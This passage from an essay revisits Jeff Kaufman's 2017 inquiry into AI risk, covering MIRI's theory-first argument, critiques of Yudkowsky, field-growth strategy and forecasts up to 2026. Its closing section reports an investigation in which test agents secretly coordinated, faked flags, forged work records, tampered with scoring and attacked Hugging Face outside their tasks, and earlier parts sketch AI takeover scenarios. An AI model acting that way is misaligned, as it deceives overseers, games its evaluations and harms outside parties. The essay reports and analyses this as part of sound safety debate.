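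Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their own book-length case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. In its takeover story, an AI copies itself across the internet, builds robot factories and invents self-replicating nanotechnology. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post of the same name that a large part of him still felt that "there must be practical bottlenecks" that the book had not fully accounted for. Turry also had nanoassemblers, so Aaronson, a sympathetic reader, had much the same difficulty as Kaufman had eight years earlier.

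Less sympathetic readers doubted that there was an argument to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that no single text unifies the AI safety community. They had a stake in the question, since their critics were telling them that the work of their company, Mechanize, would destroy the world. But people without such a stake have also found the case hard to pin down. For *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought and needed several months. He struggled to write the result as an essay, so he wrote it as an imaginary interview.

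Barnett and colleagues also objected that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a LessWrong reply, argues that an AI may not try to escape or take over unless it knows that it can. That is reasonable, and it means good behaviour by weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones. But it also partly supports the complaint, because it leaves few observations that could count in favour of safety.

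In January 2026, *Precedents for the Unprecedented* matched historical cases to thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong. One reader planned to use it whenever someone asked how an AI could take over. Such precedents show that a step is possible, though people carried out the takeovers in them. By September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) could cite real events involving AI systems themselves, including the attack that OpenAI's agents made on the company Hugging Face that summer.

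### The argument for theory first

MIRI's case for agent foundations does not rest on a scenario at all. Kaufman thought the best summary of it came from Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, who had spent a long time trying to understand MIRI's reasons and did not find them convincing enough himself. It has five steps:

1. Advanced AI will affect the world enormously, and with many plausible systems people won't be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
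2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to leave the system with catastrophically wrong aims.
4. So designers who lack such a description will probably cause a catastrophe, and the right way forward is to understand the subject deeply first.
5. None of this depends on predicting a particular failure. Deep understanding is valuable because it protects against problems nobody has thought of.

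Dewey accepted the claim about intervention. Its importance depends on what happens before the point of no return. He expected at least some informative failures in earlier, weaker systems, and thought researchers looking for them would probably notice. He also granted that some failures might appear only in a system powerful enough to make them disastrous.

Dewey also agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying. One is AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect agent that would need unlimited computing power. But he knew of no case where anyone had used a complete description of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He thought that if such theories were going to help with advanced AI, some should already be useful for current AI. Engineers often build working things before they have a good theory of them, as they did with deep learning.

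The claim about minor mistakes is the weakest, and MIRI did not quite hold it. Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied to Dewey that many mistakes that look small early in a design make the system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to the early 1970s decision to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. But he did not expect a serious flaw to usually cause a catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the system wouldn't work, or that its developers would see that something was wrong and not know how to fix it in time. For that to lead to disaster, someone would have to go ahead anyway, and Dewey's steps do not include that.

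The conclusion that theory should come first also assumes that no other approach would work. Dewey thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. On this view, a rough model of human values is enough for a system to infer that people would not approve of being killed, and that it should ask when unsure. Dewey thought mature agent foundations work had about a 20% chance of helping significantly if researchers did little other safety work, and about a 10% chance given that they would do other work. He still wanted funders to support some of it, because few others would and even a 10% chance was worth something.

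Soares also played down the point about unforeseen problems. He wrote that MIRI had particular kinds of failure in mind, such as a system whose objective matches the intended one while the system is weak but diverges as it grows stronger. He expected theory to help with many of these failures at once, though research problems would not map simply onto failures. That is a sensible way to choose basic research, but it makes success hard to recognise, as Kaufman complained in 2015.

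The ML researchers Kaufman spoke to who knew of this work were mostly negative about it. Like Littman, they doubted that theory could progress without tests on real systems, and Kaufman agreed. He was "very skeptical" that theoretical work could advance an engineering field except by consolidating what people already knew, a view he based mostly on his experience with academic computer science papers.

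MIRI's best reply was Soares's appeal to Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose theories gave later engineers the right tools and a way to tell whether they were making progress. He also thought that directing a system's reasoning at the right problems would be especially hard to improvise late in development. Shannon's case suits the ML researchers better, because he developed information theory at Bell Labs, surrounded by working telephone systems. Turing is the kind of precedent MIRI needs, since he described a general-purpose computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. His example shows that theory can come first, but not how often theorists working so far ahead choose the right problem.

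The researchers' picture of MIRI was also incomplete. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, from a 2016 talk, presented a second research agenda, based on the assumption that future AI would probably resemble a more powerful version of present-day ML. MIRI later said that its main focus moved from agent foundations to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, and to policy and communications several years after that. In March 2026, according to a copy of its research page on Longterm Wiki, it was trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI through discussions with policymakers. That autumn it was running a news channel called AI StopWatch and updating a memo on China's willingness to take part in AI governance.

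### A job advertisement from 2003

Some of the hostility Kaufman met had little to do with MIRI's current research. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, posted on 27 July, Kaufman (2017) described an ML researcher with very strong negative opinions of Yudkowsky and everything the researcher associated with him, including effective altruism. For example, the researcher said that *So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer* was clearly the work of a crank. Yudkowsky wrote it in 2003, at 24, for people who might help him build an AI.

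Kaufman at first took Yudkowsky's page for a parody. In it, Yudkowsky said he wanted "True Hackers", expected to write the AI in Java, and was tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be "negatively useful". He explained that he had written much of the page to scare people away. Before settling on Java, his group had tried to create a new programming language, Flare, and promised it would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

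Kaufman asked Yudkowsky whether he retracted the text or saw it the way a scientist might see an old paper that he wouldn't write today because the field had moved on. Yudkowsky skimmed it and said it was more like the old paper. Kaufman ended by asking whether he should take the text into account in judging MIRI in 2017, but did not answer the question.

The recruitment page adds little to the better evidence that existed about MIRI's mathematics. In 2016, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. Their reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other technical research, although some reviewers found parts of it novel and impressive. The page was written fourteen years before those reviews, for a different project. Kaufman admitted that it appealed to him partly because he could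 judge it. The same researcher disliked Yudkowsky's 2007 *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, but Kaufman knew much less about that subject.

The claims about Flare have more bearing on how far to trust MIRI's judgement. Dewey could not reconstruct a fully convincing argument for agent foundations, and one of his main reasons for taking it seriously anyway was that thoughtful people at MIRI believed in it. It therefore matters whether MIRI's co-founder had been overconfident before, and the claims suggest that he had. But one old text that a critic picked out is a poor sample of anyone's judgement. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* later used a longer list of examples to argue that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers. Its author later thought the post had not supported that claim well enough and should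 have been clearer about how the examples were chosen.

It is fairer to compare Yudkowsky's forecasts with those other people made alongside him. In a discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one commenter thought Christiano had a better predictive record than Yudkowsky, though not by a huge margin, and that Christiano had apparently lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

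What someone thinks of Yudkowsky doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns against thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way" but still maps out the risks.

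## What Kaufman concluded and how it has held up

Kaufman ended his project undecided about how much priority AI risk deserved. In September 2017 he still recommended that AI safety grow slowly and consistently as a field, and that the people best suited to the work go into it.

Kaufman had heard predictions ranging from "overwhelmingly likely to go badly" to "overwhelmingly likely to go well". Highly qualified researchers disagreed even about how capable ML systems already were. He did not think he could settle this as an outsider, and suggested bringing people with different views together so they could understand each other faster.

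### The case for slow growth

Kaufman thought that if human-level AI was only a few breakthroughs or hardware improvements away, it was very important to understand current systems and get them to do what people want. Research on learning goals from human preferences would then be directly relevant, as would better ways to see how a neural network represents concepts.

Kaufman thought AGI was still "pretty far" off, in both time and technical work, and that this made the case for safety work weaker and more complicated. Early research can open up paths for later research, but research done later is easier, because hardware and the rest of AI have improved, and is less likely to turn out not to apply. From talking to researchers, he leaned towards thinking that the advantages of waiting were greater.

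That left field building, which means training researchers, developing a culture of doing the work well and creating a respectable academic path, so that these are already in place if safety ever becomes urgent. Kaufman thought this would normally take a lot of resources, but that making current systems safer was generally good ML work anyway. He also worried that the ML community might come to think of safety as "not the kind of thing we do". He thought some people should always be working on safety, because systems might go from clearly not very capable to extremely capable with little warning.

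Kaufman thought most of the value of safety work in 2017 came from building the field. He expected the research itself to be moderately more efficient later, when existing researchers would also find it more compelling.

### The cryonics comparison

Kaufman's worry about the ML field turning against safety came partly from Open Philanthropy's notes on how new research fields grow. The notes covered the failures of cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope that future doctors can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology (the idea of building things atom by atom with tiny machines).

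In July, Kaufman drew a general pattern from these cases. Advocates publicise a field heavily before it has had any scientific success, and scientists in neighbouring areas come to oppose it. The field then makes little progress because it lacks people who could do substantial technical work. Kaufman thought scientists also start to avoid topics bordering the field. In his conclusion he cited the split between cryonics advocates and cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living tissue.

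He thought superintelligence risk "could go either way". He feared a similar split because the researchers he talked to often had a very negative view of MIRI's work and of Elon Musk's recent public comments. He therefore weakly favored developing safety work mainly within ML, where researchers would be less likely to dismiss the people doing it as cranks.

The comparison suggests how growing too fast could do harm as well as waste money, but two failed fields are weak evidence. Cryonics might have stayed small whatever its advocates did, because nobody knew how to revive a frozen person, and cryobiologists may have opposed it for that reason. To find out how often early publicity ruins a field, someone would also have to count the fields that survived it. Rocket enthusiasts, for example, promoted space travel decades before anyone reached orbit, and engineers joined them.

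The idea's strangeness did put some people off. The blogger henryaj writes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that the journalist Dylan Matthews later admitted he had failed to take AI risk seriously because it was weird. But ML researchers did not reject safety in the way Kaufman feared. The main AI companies set up safety teams, and by 2023 most ML researchers in the AI Impacts survey wanted work on AI's risks to be given higher priority. Publicity about the danger also grew enormously in those years. Such publicity probably does less damage once the technology visibly works.

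### Does disagreement favour going slowly?

Expert disagreement alone doesn't support slow growth. Someone could instead conclude that if well-qualified people can't rule out a near-term catastrophe, it makes sense to prepare quickly. Kaufman also needed to assume that there was enough time and that growing too slowly would not be much worse than growing too fast.

Kaufman relied on his own impression that AGI was far off. This is in tension with his admission that he didn't know enough about ML to judge how capable systems would soon be. He said openly that his conclusion was mainly for himself, but much of his recommendation depends on his impression about timing.

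To see how much timing matters, suppose a field starts with 50 researchers. If it grows by 20% a year, it will have about 124 after five years and nearly 12,000 after thirty. If it grows by 50% a year, it will have about 380 after five years. Slow growth is fine if the critical period is thirty years away, but if it is five years away, the field will have only a third as many people as it would have had with fast growth.

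The consequences of a mistake also matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI will come soon, and faster growth helps only if it does. Faster growth is then worth funding if its benefit in that case would be more than ten times its cost. That is not a high bar for something that noticeably reduces the chance of a global catastrophe.

Kaufman could reply that there are downsides besides the money spent. A field that recruits too fast and publishes poor work may lose the respect of ML researchers and be weaker when people need it. That's reasonable, but it makes his recommendation depend heavily on the cryonics comparison.

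His point about warning is also a reason not to grow the field slowly. A PhD takes about five years, so if dangerous systems arrive two years after the first clear signs, anyone who starts training when those signs appear will be too late. Kaufman accepted that some people should already be working on safety, but he found it hard to tell how many would be good. Without a number, it is hard to say whether the field later grew faster or slower than he wanted.

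### What became of the 2017 expectations

Kaufman had begun by asking whether scaling up current approaches would be enough for AGI, which Amodei thought possible and Littman and Wiedenbeck doubted.

The systems that now come closest to AGI came from scaling up deep learning. They are very large neural networks trained first on huge amounts of text and other data, and then with reinforcement learning. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, on 12 June 2017, two weeks before Kaufman announced his inquiry.

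Littman could fairly point out that researchers needed new ideas to get this far, such as training models to reason at length before they answer. But these ideas extended deep learning rather than replacing it, which is close to what Christiano meant by prosaic AGI. Wiedenbeck had expected deep learning to solve specific problems within a very different kind of system. That could still prove true of AGI, but it poorly describes how AI has developed so far.

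Learning from human preferences became far more important than the two professors expected. OpenAI applied it to language models and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach. This is evidence against Kaufman's view that the advantages of waiting outweighed the advantages of early groundwork. But it isn't conclusive, since the mathematics of learning from comparisons was already decades old, and someone might have applied the method to language models without the earlier work on games and robots.

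The method's success also complicates the case for differential progress. Kaufman saw it as an advantage that safety work was usually good ML work too. But human feedback made chatbots much more useful, which probably brought more money into AI and sped it up. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, now one of the leading developers. A fair account of the work's benefits for safety has to subtract the harm from having less time to prepare, though none of this shows that the work was a mistake.

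Littman and Wiedenbeck may still be right that such work would not make AGI safe. In *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credited Christiano with inventing the method and reported that Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano hopes AI systems will work out the solution themselves while AI is improving very fast.

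Kaufman also forecast, in a footnote to his conclusion, that the technology of 2017 would be enough for "massive technological unemployment" even if computers stopped getting faster and nobody had any new theoretical insights. Progress did not stop, so nobody can test this directly. But AI has improved enormously since then without causing mass unemployment, which suggests that he overestimated how quickly employers could put it to use.

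He also bet someone he called Dave, at odds of 1:9, on whether there would be driverless cars within ten years. Whoever staked the smaller amount would break even with a 10% chance of winning. Kaufman mentioned the bet in his 18 July update but did not say which side he had taken or what would count as having driverless cars. If a taxi service in some cities is enough, they arrived years ago, since Waymo has sold rides to the public in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020. If the bet was about cars that can drive themselves anywhere, they probably won't arrive by July 2027.

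### The end of the ten-year window

The ten-year period in Kaufman's withdrawn hypothesis about technical distance also ends in July 2027. The hypothesis's threshold was a 10% chance that current systems would lead to AGI.

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who worked on it thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Some of that probability falls after July 2027, when Kaufman's ten-year period ends, so even these forecasters were not saying that AGI would probably arrive within it.

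On the same day, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued against treating AI as something like a separate species in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They called it a "normal" technology, a category in which they also put electricity and the internet. In the new essay, all three expected AI to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that it would automate AI research, but they thought its effects would depend more on how fast people and organisations changed. They also saw a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones.

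That gap matters for Kaufman's question because AGI must be able to do both kinds of task. The main evidence in the AI Futures Project's update was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. This is good evidence that AI can help improve AI, but weaker evidence that it will soon be as good as people at, say, running a school.

Both groups have moved a long way from the view Kaufman attributed to most ML researchers in 2017, that AGI was too far away to tell what it would be like. Even if AGI doesn't arrive by July 2027, that won't show a 10% estimate was too high, since something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. But AI has come close enough that an estimate below 1% looks much too confident.

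People who study AI closely still disagree about timing, but their recommendations now depend on it less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a critic of the case for AI doom. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that rapid AI progress would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil thought it about 20% likely, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either figure was high enough that society needs a workable plan. Erdil's 20% is twice the 10% in Kaufman's hypothesis and covers about two years instead of ten.

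Christiano is now among the most worried. According to Patel, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. In *Driverless*, the journalist Paul Wells (2026) reported a lecture in which Christiano called an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He meant a takeover in which AI systems with their own goals are in charge and people can no longer stop them.

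### Kaufman in 2026

After his 2017 conclusion, Kaufman filed no posts under AI risk on his blog for seven years, until *Personal AI Planning* in November 2024, but he still thought about the subject. In one later post he recalled not much liking any of the catastrophe examples from 2017, and described one he now found "pretty plausible", in which someone asks a language model how to kill everyone and it walks them through creating a pandemic. A commenter doubted that this counted as superintelligence. It is a different risk from the one Kaufman had investigated, because the person supplies the goal and the AI only needs to provide enough knowledge of biology. But each step is easy to imagine, so the example avoids his old complaint.

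Kaufman's blog also lists *Reviewing my 2017 AI Risk Project* among the posts that link back to his original plan. By late 2026 he was openly alarmed. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026), which he posted on LessWrong as jefftk, he discussed a 1964 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good had argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could control it. Kaufman thought this was becoming more relevant, citing the AI Futures Project's new forecast and recent reports on AI automating AI research. He warned that disastrous mistakes were likely at the current "frantic pace." He had attended a protest for AI regulation the day before.

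Kaufman still did not consider himself an ML expert, and he left the paper's more technical ideas to an appendix written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. His lack of expertise had kept him from reaching a verdict in 2017, but he reached one in 2026, when he had much more public evidence.

Kaufman opened *Why I'm Scared About AI* (5 December 2026) by writing that nobody should be confident that AI will go well. He accused AI companies of rushing to build machines that would outthink all of humanity, when the companies did not know how to control such machines or give them human values. He compared the companies to people who have strapped everyone into an unfinished aeroplane and are accelerating towards the edge of a canyon. They might finish the plane in time, but he wanted to hit the brakes. He explained that things were not in good shape and that there might be very little time left to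 influence the future.

For evidence, he turned to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traced the attack to tests that OpenAI started in early July. Agents had to break into software and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove they had succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given those tasks.

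The agents discovered that they could leave each other messages in the system from which they installed software. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they thought the automated scorer would also check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They looked for ways to forge those records, swap the software they were meant to attack for an easier version, or tamper with the scoring itself. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face, even though agents recognised this was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to get around, so the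 flags alone would have been enough.

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where it notes otherwise.

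Kaufman acknowledged that the attack stayed on computers and hurt nobody, but he worried about what it revealed about alignment and how careful developers were. He also wrote that the agents had tried to hide what they had done. METR's findings offer limited support for this. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained successful forgeries, all of them small, and the agents forged records mainly to fool the scorer.

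The attack is therefore better evidence for the worry about objectives that Kaufman described in 2017 than for a plan to seize power. The agents were trying to get a passing score, which was only a stand-in for what OpenAI wanted to measure. The attack also bears on one of his original guesses, that companies might solve the problem simply because they want AI systems that do as they are told. OpenAI presumably wanted this, but according to Kaufman its staff were not watching closely enough to notice what the agents were doing.
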